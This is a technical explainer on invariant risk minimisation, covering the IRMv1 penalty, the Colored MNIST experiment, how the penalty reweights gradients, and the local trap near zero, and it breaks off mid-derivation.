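# Training dynamics of invariant risk minimisation: how the IRM penalty changes which features a network learns

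## Training environments, spurious features and the IRM objective

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a predictor on data from several sources to use relations that hold in all of them and ignore those that are strong in one source but weak or reversed in another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method because machine learning models often do well on data that resemble their training set and badly once circumstances change. The practical form of IRM adds a penalty to the training loss, so gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting a model's parameters by small amounts in the direction that lowers the loss) has to reduce this penalty as well as the prediction error.

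In the standard example of a spurious feature, a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels on sand. A network that labels green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel" gets most of the training set right but fails on a cow at the beach. The beach example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial tagging service on pictures of cows. The service tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

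"Recognition in Terra Incognita" is mostly about camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that biologists fix at one spot in the wild. A classifier trained at ten locations misclassified 19.06% of animal images from those locations and 41.04% from new ones, although the species and region were the same. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high.

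In the vocabulary of this field each camera location is an environment: one of several data sources or conditions, each with its own joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. For text, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, where the task is the same and the vocabulary and local biases differ. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

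$$R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)\right],$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from the true label. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools all the data and minimises the average loss, which, with equally many examples from each environment, comes to minimising the sum of the $R^e(f)$ over the training environments.

An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, as the shape of a cow presumably does. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but the strength or sign of its relation to the label changes between environments. The doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021), which extends the 2019 paper, gives the example of two sets of training photographs, one with 80% of the cows on pasture and the other with 90%. When the sets are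 pooled in equal parts, 85% of the cows are on pasture, and nothing in the ERM objective discourages using grass to predict the label. Pooling removes the difference between 80% and 90%, which is the only evidence in the data that grass is not part of what defines a cow.

What one would like to minimise is the risk in environments that nobody has sampled yet. The usual formalisation is the worst case over the set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ of all environments that might turn up:

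$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^e(f).$$

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy in an environment whose distribution differs from those of all the training environments. Arjovsky defines OOD risk as a predictor's maximum risk across environments, and acknowledges that this definition has weaknesses. If some environments are noisier than others, the noisiest one determines the maximum, and two predictors that tie there count as equal even if one is much better everywhere else. An average weighted by how likely each environment is would avoid this, but people can rarely specify the probability distribution over environments or compute the integrals it requires.

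Robust optimisation minimises the worst risk among the *training* environments. Arjovsky proves that, under standard regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. It therefore amounts to ERM with different weights, and no weighting of an 80% environment and a 90% environment produces one in which the grass does not help predict the label.

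### A cause, an effect and three regressions

Example 1 of the 2019 paper strips the problem down to two numbers, $X_1$ and $X_2$, from which one has to predict a third, $Y$. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, an essay by one of IRM's inventors, restates it as follows (each arrow means that the right-hand side generates the left, and the second argument of $\mathcal{N}$ is a variance):

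$$X_1\leftarrow\mathcal{N}(0,e^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,e^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

$X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The environment $e$ sets the scale of the noise. There are three least-squares regressions to try, and their weights come out like this:

| Inputs used | Weights on $(X_1,X_2)$ | $e=0.1$ | $e=1$ | $e=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | $(1,\;0)$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
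| $X_2$ only | $(0,\;e^2/(e^2+\tfrac12))$ | (0, 0.02) | (0, 0.67) | (0, 0.995) |
| Both | $(1/(e^2+1),\;e^2/(e^2+1))$ | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.01, 0.99) |

Only the regression on the cause, $X_1$, has weights that do not depend on $e$. The weights of the other two change because $X_2$ contains information about the noise in $Y$ that $X_1$ lacks, and this information becomes more useful as $e$ rises. At $e=10$, the regression on $X_1$ has a mean squared error of 100, against 0.99 for the regression on both inputs. Minimising training error in noisy environments therefore puts nearly all the weight on the effect, $X_2$. At $e=0.1$, those same weights give an error of 0.98, where $X_1$ alone would have given 0.01.

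If only the noise scale changed between environments, the predictor $\hat Y=X_2$ would have an error of exactly 1 in every environment, while the error of $\hat Y=X_1$ is $e^2$ and grows without limit. The effect, $X_2$, would then be the safer choice by the worst-case criterion. The argument for $X_1$ therefore needs a wider set of possible environments, which Arjovsky and colleagues assume. They let an environment replace the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, for instance by holding $X_2$ constant, provided that no variable becomes its own indirect cause, the mean of $Y$ given its direct causes does not change, and the variance of $Y$ given those causes stays within a finite range.

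The thesis gives a clearer variant, in which both noises on the cause side have variance 1 and the last equation becomes $X_2\leftarrow\beta(e)Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, where $\beta(e)$ can be any real number. With training environments at $\beta=10$ and $\beta=20$, $X_2$ is an almost perfect predictor. But any nonzero weight on it leads to unbounded risk as $\beta$ grows, so $f(X)=X_1$ is the only linear predictor with a finite worst-case risk. Neither ERM nor robust optimisation finds this predictor, although the training data contain evidence against using $X_2$, because its best weight differs between the two environments.

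In Example 1, the spurious feature lowers the training risk, so ERM uses it no matter how much data is available. The cow and camel problem is different because an animal's shape determines the label completely, while the background matches the label perhaps 90% of the time. Arjovsky notes that, given unlimited data from even one sufficiently varied environment, ERM would use shape. Networks use the background because the data are limited and the networks have more parameters than examples. The term "spurious correlation" therefore covers two different problems, and a method that solves the first may not solve the second.

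### From the constraint to the penalty

IRM splits the predictor in two. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction (the name "classifier" sticks even when the task is regression). The original problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}},$$

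with $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ the set of training environments. In words: find a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in each environment separately, and among such representations take the one with the lowest total risk. In Example 1 a representation that keeps $X_1$ and deletes $X_2$ qualifies, since the best weight is 1 everywhere. One that keeps both does not.

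The constraint can also be stated statistically. For the squared and logistic losses, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that if $w$ may be any function, the constraint holds exactly when the average label, given a value of $\Phi(X)$, is the same in every environment where that value occurs. For the cross-entropy loss, Lopez-Paz writes the constraint as the conditional independence $Y\perp E\mid\Phi(X)$, where $E$ is the index of the environment. This means that once the features are known, the environment gives no further information about the label.

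The problem is very hard to solve in this form because it has two levels. Checking whether a candidate $\Phi$ is allowed requires solving a separate minimisation in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues turn the problem into a trainable one in several steps.

They begin by softening the constraint. In place of a hard requirement they minimise

$$\sum_{e}\left[R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,D(w,\Phi,e)\right],$$

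where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and the penalty strength $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between predictive power and invariance. Everything now hangs on the choice of $D$, which has to be something that gradient descent can work with.

For a linear $w$ and the squared loss the best classifier in each environment has a closed form,

$$w^e_\Phi=\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y],$$

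with the expectations taken in environment $e$. The natural candidate for $D$ is then the squared distance $\|w-w^e_\Phi\|^2$. Example 1 shows why it fails. Take the representation $\Phi_c(X)=(X_1,\,cX_2)$, where the dial $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ gets through, and hold $w$ at the invariant solution $(1,0)$. At $c=0$ the distance is zero, as it should be. For any other $c$, however small, least squares undoes the shrinkage by blowing up the second weight to $\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{e^2}{e^2+1}$, and the penalty works out as

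$$\left(\frac{e^2}{e^2+1}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

With $e=1$, this penalty is 0.5 at $c=1$, about 25 at $c=0.1$ and about 2,500 at $c=0.01$. It grows without bound as $c$ approaches zero, but is 0 at $c=0$, the right answer. From any nonzero $c$, gradient descent on this penalty would push $c$ away from zero, towards more of the spurious feature.

The inverse matrix causes the trouble, so they get rid of it. The best classifier satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w=\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and one can simply measure by how much a given $w$ violates them:

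$$D_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\left\|\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\right\|^2.$$

On the same example this comes to $c^2e^4$, a plain parabola with its minimum at $c=0$.

The new penalty also has a flaw. Multiplying the representation by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing the classifier by $\gamma$ leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies $D_{\text{lin}}$ by $\gamma^2$. A network could therefore bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without becoming more invariant. Fixing $w$ at some nonzero value and searching over $\Phi$ alone prevents this rescaling. It does so without loss of generality, because an invertible change to $\Phi$ can absorb a change in $w$.

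How simple can that fixed value be? A single number, 1, turns out to be enough in the linear case, and Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper is the justification. Let $\Phi$ be a matrix, let $v=\Phi^\top w$ be the resulting linear predictor, and let each $R^e$ be convex and differentiable. Then $v$ comes from a representation on which one $w$ is optimal in all environments if and only if

$$v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0\quad\text{for every } e.$$

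If $w$ is optimal in environment $e$, the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$ is zero, so $\Phi\nabla R^e(v)=0$, and multiplying by $w^\top$ gives the condition $v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0$. Conversely, if $v$ is orthogonal to all the gradients, there is a matrix $\Phi$ that maps every gradient to zero and still satisfies $v=\Phi^\top w$ for some $w$. The quantity $v^\top\nabla R^e(v)$ equals the derivative of $R^e(w\cdot v)$ with respect to a scalar $w$ at $w=1$. We can therefore test a linear predictor for invariance by checking whether scaling its output slightly up or down would reduce the risk in any environment.

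That test makes sense for other losses and for neural networks too, and writing it down for them gives IRMv1, the practical version:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,G_e^2\right],\qquad G_e=\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire network, including its last layer, and outputs the prediction directly. The scalar $w=1$ is a dummy classifier, and Grunenwald and colleagues stress that training never changes it. It exists only so that the risk can be differentiated with respect to it, and the gradient of the penalty flows through it into the parameters of $\Phi$. The scale gradient $G_e$ is negative when more confident outputs would lower the risk in environment $e$, and positive when less confident outputs would. In practice, one estimates $G_e^2$ by multiplying the gradients from two separate random batches, because squaring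 the gradient of one batch would add its sampling noise to the penalty.

Theorem 4 covers only linear predictors and convex risks, so it does not extend to IRMv1 with a deep network, which is not linear in its input and whose risk is not convex in its parameters. Even in the linear case, the useless predictor $v=0$ has zero penalty, so IRMv1 depends on the ordinary loss to rule it out. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the solutions of the orthogonality conditions can form several disconnected sets, one of them containing $v=0$, which makes the result of training sensitive to initialisation. They also left open whether some non-invariant predictors might have both a low penalty and a low loss, and Kamath and colleagues later found some that do.

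IRMv1 works as intended on Example 1. The 2019 paper tested a larger version, with ten-dimensional causes and effects, three training environments and, in some variants, a hidden common cause. IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in all eight set-ups, mostly by orders of magnitude. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by a group that includes three of IRM's inventors, compared IRMv1 with ERM and with an "oracle", an ERM model trained on data whose spurious features had been shuffled so that they were no longer useful for prediction. On a ten-dimensional Example 1, the mean squared errors in three environments were 0.20, 11.98 and 21.27 for IRMv1; 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93 for the oracle; and 1.62, 14.25 and 24.22 for ERM.

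The same group wrote a linear version of the cows and camels problem, with the "animal" features scaled down to a hundredth of their size and a background that agrees with the animal 95 to 99% of the time. IRMv1 misclassified 42% to 50% of the test examples, ERM did marginally better, and the oracle made no errors. A model needs very large weights to use the animal features, and gradient descent is slow to build them. An invariance penalty also does little to change a model that already fits its training data using the background. In a later remark on the original paper's web page, its writers link to these tests and concede that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", though they thought it too early to give up.

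### Colored MNIST

IRM became known through a synthetic experiment based on MNIST, a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned MNIST into a two-class problem with a misleading colour cue. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped it with probability 0.25 to produce the label that the model has to predict. To choose the colour, they copied this final label and flipped the copy with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. They coloured the digit red if the resulting value was 1 and green if it was 0.

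Shape, the invariant feature, therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour, the spurious feature, agrees 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. The label noise is essential because without it shape would predict the label perfectly and ERM would favour it, as in the cow example. The noise makes colour the better predictor in both training environments, as in Example 1.

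Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two bits, giving a two-feature model that can be solved by hand. Let $Y$, $X_1$ (shape) and $X_2$ (colour) each be $+1$ or $-1$, with the agreement rates just given, and let the predictor be $f=uX_1+vX_2$. The weights $u$ and $v$ are its feature loadings, which measure how strongly it depends on shape and on colour. With the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-Y)^2$, the ERM solution they report corresponds to $u\approx0.29$ and $v\approx0.60$, so the sign of the prediction always follows the colour. IRM gives $u=0.5$ and $v=0$. When colour reverses in the test environment, the ERM predictor is wrong 90% of the time and its loss is 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero. The IRM predictor's loss is 0.375, the same as in training.

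For this loss, the scale gradient is $G_e=\mathbb{E}[f^2]-\mathbb{E}[fY]$. For the ERM predictor, $G_e$ is about $-0.042$ in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and $+0.042$ where it is right 80% of the time. Rescaling the outputs to be about 7% larger would minimise the risk in the first environment, while making them about 8% smaller would minimise it in the second. The two gradients cancel when added in ERM, but IRMv1 squares them before adding, which prevents them from cancelling. For the IRM predictor, both gradients are zero.

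With a real network on the real images, the 2019 results, as means and standard deviations over ten runs, were these:

| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM (trained with IRMv1) | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model (hypothetical) | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing (hypothetical) | 50 | 50 |

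ERM behaves as the two-feature model predicts. Its training accuracy exceeds 85%, the most that any rule based on shape and colour can reach on the pooled data, so the network must also have memorised some of the noisy labels. IRM's training accuracy is more than 16 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy is almost 50 points higher.

The grayscale model, which cannot use colour because its images contain none, beats IRM by 6.1 points in test accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues call it only slightly better, but the gap seems larger than that. IRM's accuracy also drops by 3.9 points from training to test, compared with 0.5 for the grayscale model, so the IRM model probably still depends on colour to some extent. To investigate this, they plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output, separately for each environment. The curves would coincide for a perfectly invariant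 model. The IRM model's curves were much closer together than the ERM model's, but they diverged at extreme outputs, and Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that too few images produce such outputs for the penalty to estimate the difference reliably.

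## How the penalty changes the gradient

IRMv1 trains the same parameters on the same data as ERM, but it changes how much each example contributes to a gradient step and in which direction. Both changes follow from the chain rule, and the formula is short for the logistic loss, the usual choice for two-class problems.

### The push on a single example

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the network's output is $f(x)$, and the margin is $z=y\,f(x)$. The margin is positive when the output has the right sign, and large when the network is right and confident. The logistic loss is $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. Its first derivative, $\ell'(z)=-1/(1+e^{z})$, is always negative, and its second derivative, $\ell''(z)=e^{z}/(1+e^{z})^2$, is always positive.

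Multiplying the output by the dummy classifier $w$ multiplies every margin by $w$, so the scale gradient is

$$G_e=\frac{d}{dw}\,\text{mean}_e\big[\ell(wz)\big]\Big|_{w=1}=\text{mean}_e\big[\ell'(z)\,z\big].$$

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write the penalty in this form and track this mean to see whether the penalty has converged.

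Now differentiate $R^e+\lambda G_e^2$ with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$. The loss contributes $\text{mean}_e[\ell'(z)\nabla_\theta z]$. The squared term contributes $2\lambda G_e\nabla_\theta G_e$, and by the product rule the gradient of $\ell'(z)\,z$ is $(\ell'(z)+z\ell''(z))\nabla_\theta z$. Adding the two gives

$$\nabla_\theta\left[R^e+\lambda G_e^2\right]=\text{mean}_e\big[c_e(z)\,\nabla_\theta z\big],\qquad c_e(z)=\ell'(z)+2\lambda G_e\big(\ell'(z)+z\,\ell''(z)\big).$$

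Compared with ERM, the penalty changes only the coefficient of $\nabla_\theta z$, the direction in parameter space that raises this example's margin fastest. We call $-c_e(z)$ the push on the example. Because descent moves against the gradient, a positive push raises the margin and a negative one lowers it. Under ERM the push is $-\ell'(z)$, which is always between 0 and 1 and is largest for examples that the network gets badly wrong.

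$G_e$ is an average over the whole environment. Two examples with the same margin therefore get different pushes if they come from environments with different scale gradients. The table shows this for $\lambda=100$ and scale gradients of $-0.01$ and $+0.01$ (a worked example, not measurements from a trained network):

| Margin $z$ | Push under ERM | Push where $G_e=-0.01$ | Push where $G_e=+0.01$ |
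|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | −1.30 | 3.06 |
| −1 | 0.73 | −1.12 | 2.59 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.09 |

In the environment with $G_e=-0.01$, larger outputs would lower the loss, and the penalty shrinks if $G_e$ rises towards zero. Each example contributes $\ell'(z)\,z$ to $G_e$, which falls until the margin $z$ reaches about 1.28, then climbs back towards zero. The penalty term therefore pushes margins below 1.28 down and margins above 1.28 up. At this $\lambda$, it makes the network worse on examples it already gets wrong and more confident on those it gets clearly right. In the other environment, the penalty term has the opposite sign, and examples with margins of zero or less get at least three times their usual push.

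No single example can contribute less than about $-0.28$ to an environment's scale gradient, but a confident mistake contributes roughly the size of its margin, which has no upper limit. A few such mistakes can be enough to make the environment's scale gradient positive.

Early in training all margins are close to zero, and the formula simplifies. There $\ell'(z)\approx-\tfrac12$, the term $z\ell''(z)$ is negligible, and $G_e\approx-\tfrac12 m_e$, where $m_e$ is the mean margin in environment $e$. The push on every example in the environment is then about

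$$\tfrac12\,(1-\lambda m_e).$$

It starts at the ERM value of one half, shrinks as the network learns, and changes sign when the mean margin reaches $1/\lambda$. At $\lambda=100$ this happens at a mean margin of 0.01. A network with that margin gives the correct class a probability of 0.5025, so it has barely begun to learn. Values of $\lambda$ this large and far larger are normal in practice. For the main part of training on Colored MNIST, Kamath and colleagues drew $\lambda$ at random between 100 and 1,000,000, so the sign changes at mean margins between 0.01 and 0.000001.

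The push can reverse in one environment before another. Suppose that at $\lambda=100$ the mean margins are 0.012 in one environment and 0.009 in the other. The push is then $-0.10$ on every example in the first and $+0.05$ on every example in the second. If the network is picking up a spurious feature, margins grow fastest in the environment where that feature is most reliable, so the push reverses there first. This reweighting is useful, but the formula contains only margins, so anything that raises the mean margin far enough reverses the push, whether the feature responsible is invariant or spurious.

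### Shape and colour after ordinary training

We can follow both loadings in the two-feature model, $f=uX_1+vX_2$ with the squared loss. Let $r$ be the correlation between shape and label, and $s_e$ the correlation between colour and label in environment $e$. With the flip rates of Colored MNIST, $r=0.75-0.25=0.5$. The value of $s_e$ is 0.8 in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and 0.6 where it is right 80% of the time.

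Both features have mean square 1, and because they err independently of each other, their correlation is $rs_e$. The scale gradient $\mathbb{E}[f^2]-\mathbb{E}[fY]$ therefore expands to

$$G_e=u^2+v^2+2rs_e\,uv-ru-s_ev.$$

The model and this equation come from Kamath and colleagues. The steps, thresholds and stopping points below are illustrations computed from both, not published results.

ERM minimises the average loss, in which colour has the average correlation 0.7. Setting both derivatives to zero gives two linear equations,

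$$u+0.35\,v=0.5,\qquad v+0.35\,u=0.7,$$

with the solution $u=0.291$, $v=0.598$. It is no accident that the scale gradients there, $-0.042$ in the 90% environment and $+0.042$ in the 80% one, are equal and opposite. Rescaling the output is one of the changes over which ERM has already optimised, so at its minimum the scale gradients must add up to zero. Chen and colleagues rely on the same fact when they analyse a network at the end of ERM training.

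With the penalty on at $\lambda=100$ and the squared loss $\ell(z)=\tfrac12(1-z)^2$, the push becomes $(1-z)+2\lambda G_e(1-2z)$. The model has only four kinds of image, so all the pushes fit in one table. The last column gives each push multiplied by the share of such images in the environment, summed over the two environments.

| Image | Margin | ERM push | 90% environment: share, push | 80% environment: share, push | Net push |
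|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour right | 0.89 | 0.11 | 67.5%, +6.71 | 60%, −6.49 | +0.64 |
| Colour right, shape wrong | 0.31 | 0.69 | 22.5%, −2.57 | 20%, +3.96 | +0.21 |
| Shape right, colour wrong | −0.31 | 1.31 | 7.5%, −12.40 | 15%, +15.02 | +1.32 |
| Both wrong | −0.89 | 1.89 | 2.5%, −21.69 | 5%, +25.47 | +0.73 |

The penalty's largest net push is on the margin of images whose shape indicates the correct label and whose colour indicates the wrong one. These images are twice as common in the 80% environment, where the penalty pushes their margin up. Putting more weight on shape and less on colour raises that margin.

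The full gradient confirms this. Raising $u$ increases the margin where shape is right and reduces it where shape is wrong, so the total for $u$ is $0.64+1.32-0.21-0.73=1.02$. The corresponding total for the colour weight $v$ is $0.64+0.21-1.32-0.73=-1.20$. A step of size 0.001 takes $u$ from 0.2906 to 0.2916 and $v$ from 0.5983 to 0.5971. The ordinary loss has zero gradient at the ERM solution, so the penalty alone determines the direction of this step. Chen and colleagues prove that a small convolutional network with linear activations moves the same way after enough ERM training.

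Most images get pushes more than ten times their usual size, although both scale gradients are only 0.042 from zero. Small errors in estimating $G_e$ can therefore change the pushes a lot. In the 90% environment, the individual terms $z(z-1)$, whose mean is $G_e$, have a standard deviation of 0.31. With 55 images, the standard error of the mean is about as large as $G_e$ itself, and reducing it to a tenth of $G_e$ takes more than 5,000 images. The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published estimates the penalty from two random halves of the data, so the push on an image depends on the scale gradient of the half that does not contain it. Splitting the data does not remove this noise, and in a small batch all the pushes in an environment can easily have the wrong sign.

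Why use such a large $\lambda$ at all? The ERM predictor has an average training loss of 0.218 and the invariant predictor $(0.5,0)$ has 0.375. The gap is 0.157 per environment, whereas the squared scale gradient that has to outweigh it is only 0.0018. The invariant predictor gets the better score on the IRMv1 objective only when

$$\lambda>\frac{0.157}{0.0018}\approx87.$$

The IRM penalty squares the gradient, which shrinks small violations of invariance even further. The invariant predictor can also beat ERM without minimising the penalised loss. At $\lambda=87$ the invariant and ERM predictors both have a penalised loss of about 0.375 per environment, but the predictor $(0.5,0.35)$, which still uses colour, has a loss of 0.279.

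### Where both scale gradients vanish

Suppose $\lambda$ is so large that only predictors with no penalty at all are acceptable. Kamath and colleagues show how to find them, with a calculation they owe to Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors. Both scale gradients have to be zero, so their difference must be zero too. Subtracting one from the other removes every term that does not contain $s_e$. With $r=0.5$ and colour correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, what remains is

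$$0.2\,v\,(u-1)=0.$$

Either $v=0$ or $u=1$. If $v=0$, the condition $G_e=0$ reduces to $u(u-0.5)=0$, so $u$ is 0.5 or 0. If $u=1$, the terms in $s_e$ cancel and $G_e=v^2+0.5$, which is positive for every $v$. Only two predictors of the form $uX_1+vX_2$ therefore have zero penalty: $(0.5,0)$, the invariant predictor, and $(0,0)$, which ignores the image. (This depends on how well shape predicts the label. At $r=0.8$ there are two further zeros, and both use colour.)

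The predictors with $G_e=0$ in one environment form an ellipse on a plot of $v$ against $u$. Outputs are too small for that environment inside the ellipse and too large outside it. The best predictor for each environment alone lies on that environment's ellipse, at $(0.21,0.71)$ for the 90% environment and $(0.35,0.49)$ for the 80% one. The ERM solution lies between these two points, inside the 90% environment's ellipse and outside the 80% environment's. The ellipses cross only at $(0.5,0)$ and the origin.

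The origin qualifies for a trivial reason: rescaling an output of zero changes nothing in any environment.

Adding more training environments that differ only in the reliability of colour will not exclude any predictor that has zero penalty in the first two. For fixed $u$ and $v$, the scale gradient changes linearly with $s_e$, so if it is zero at two values of $s_e$, it is zero at all of them. Kamath and colleagues prove this for both the squared and the logistic loss.

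### The trap near zero

The penalty is zero at both $(0,0)$ and $(0.5,0)$, while the loss is 0.5 at the first point and 0.375 at the second. The useless predictor at $(0,0)$ therefore never minimises the IRMv1 objective. But gradient descent follows the local slope, and the penalty is positive on the straight line between the two points.

One invariant feature is enough to show what this does. Remove colour, so that shape is the only input and all environments are alike. There is then nothing for an invariance penalty to correct, but the penalty is still there. With two environments it splits into two parts,

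$$G_1^2+G_2^2=\tfrac12(G_1-G_2)^2+\tfrac12(G_1+G_2)^2.$$

The first part of the penalty measures disagreement between the environments, which is what IRM is meant to remove. The second part measures whether the outputs have the wrong scale overall. At the ERM solution, the second part is zero. With a single invariant feature, the first part is zero and the whole penalty comes from the second part.

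The scale gradient is now $G=u(u-r)$. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) gives a general version of this formula for the squared loss and independent features, $|2(\Phi-W^e)^\top\Phi|$, where $\Phi$ holds the model's weights and $W^e$ the ideal weights in environment $e$. (The factor 2 appears because the loss there has no $\tfrac12$.) The accompanying proof assumes that the invariant weight reaches its correct value, since this lowers the risk and adds no penalty. That is correct once the weight reaches $r$, but any weight between 0 and $r$ incurs a penalty along the way.

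The objective per environment is

$$J(u)=\tfrac12(1-2ru+u^2)+\lambda u^2(u-r)^2,$$

and its derivative factors neatly:

$$J'(u)=(u-r)\left[1+2\lambda u(2u-r)\right].$$

One stationary point is $u=r$, the correct answer. The others are where the square bracket is zero, that is, where $4\lambda u^2-2\lambda ru+1=0$. The solutions are

$$u_\pm=\frac{r\pm\sqrt{r^2-4/\lambda}}{4}.$$

The stationary points $u_-$ and $u_+$ are real and distinct only if $\lambda>4/r^2$, which is 16 for $r=0.5$. Below 16, the objective decreases all the way from $u=0$ to $u=0.5$. Above 16, there is a second minimum at $u_-$, close to zero, and a barrier at $u_+$, which approaches $r/2$ as $\lambda$ grows.

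| $\lambda$ | Second minimum $u_-$ | Barrier $u_+$ | $J$ at second minimum | $J$ at barrier | $J$ at $u=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | none | – | – | 0.375 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 0.181 | 0.486 | 0.493 | 0.375 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.497 | 0.798 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.249 | 0.500 | 4.31 | 0.375 |

At $\lambda=20$ the barrier is small, and noise in the gradient might push a run over it. At $\lambda=100$ the barrier is 0.30 high, more than twice the 0.125 by which the loss falls when the model learns the feature completely.

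When the loading starts at zero, with $\lambda=100$ and a step size of 0.01, it reaches 0.0050, 0.0075 and 0.0089 in the first three steps and settles at 0.0104 instead of 0.5. This is the same reversal as in the per-example formula. With the squared loss, the push at small margins is about $1-2\lambda m$, which is zero at a mean margin of 0.005. A loading of 0.01 on a feature with correlation 0.5 produces that margin. A loading that starts at 0.23 falls back to 0.0104, while one that starts at 0.25 rises to 0.5.

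Larger steps do not let a run escape the trap and settle at 0.5. At $\lambda=100$, a run can settle there only if the step size is below about 0.039, and a run that starts from zero with such a step size still ends in the trap. With a step size of 0.1, the run escapes the trap but then diverges.

The logistic loss behaves in nearly the same way. With one feature that is right 75% of the time, the best loading is $\ln 3\approx1.10$. The second minimum appears at $\lambda\approx15.8$. At $\lambda=100$, this minimum is at a loading of about 0.021 and the barrier is at a loading of about 0.50.

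When colour is restored as a feature, training can get around the barrier. At $u=0.25$ and $v=0$, both scale gradients are $-0.0625$. Lowering $v$ to $-0.1$ changes them to $+0.0075$ and $-0.0075$, which makes the penalty about 70 times smaller. At $\lambda=100$, a two-feature run that starts at zero and takes small steps gets around the barrier this way, with the loading on colour ($v$) turning slightly negative while the loading on shape ($u$) grows. The run then passes close to the invariant predictor and ends near $(0.50,0.35)$, because the penalty is still too weak to keep colour out. At $\lambda=1{,}000$, the penalty blocks this route too, and the run stops at about $(0.0011,-0.0001)$. A run that starts from the ERM solution with the same $\lambda$ ends near $(0.54,0.10)$.

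Kamath and colleagues also encountered local minima in their calculations on the two-feature model. They note that the IRMv1 objective can be non-convex even with the squared loss, and that standard optimisers sometimes get stuck, so they listed all the stationary points and picked the best. The 2019 sample code, which fits a version of Example 1, multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which amounts to $\lambda=100{,}000$. It starts every weight at 1 rather than 0.

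## How feature use depends on penalty strength

Nobody knows in advance which λ a task needs, so people usually train the same model at many values of λ and compare the results. Plotting a feature's loading against λ, with one trained model per point, gives that feature's regularisation path. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, preprint, August 2026) derives the rough shape of this path from the penalty's formula and compares IRMv1 with a dozen other training methods.

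The method comes from Landau theory, a standard account of phase transitions in physics. An iron magnet loses its magnetisation as the temperature rises to a critical value. Near that value the magnetisation is small, so its lowest powers in the energy formula are enough to predict what happens. The training objective corresponds to the energy, λ to the temperature and a weight of the network to the magnetisation. A spurious feature that the penalty has nearly suppressed also has a small loading, so the lowest powers should again be enough.

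### Why the lowest power matters most

The two-feature model has one weight per feature. In a network with several layers, a feature's influence on the output is a product of weights, and the simplest case has two: $f=w\theta X$, with loading $\beta=w\theta$. Wang and colleagues train this model with the squared loss and weight decay, a small cost on the size of the weights. Without an invariance penalty the objective is

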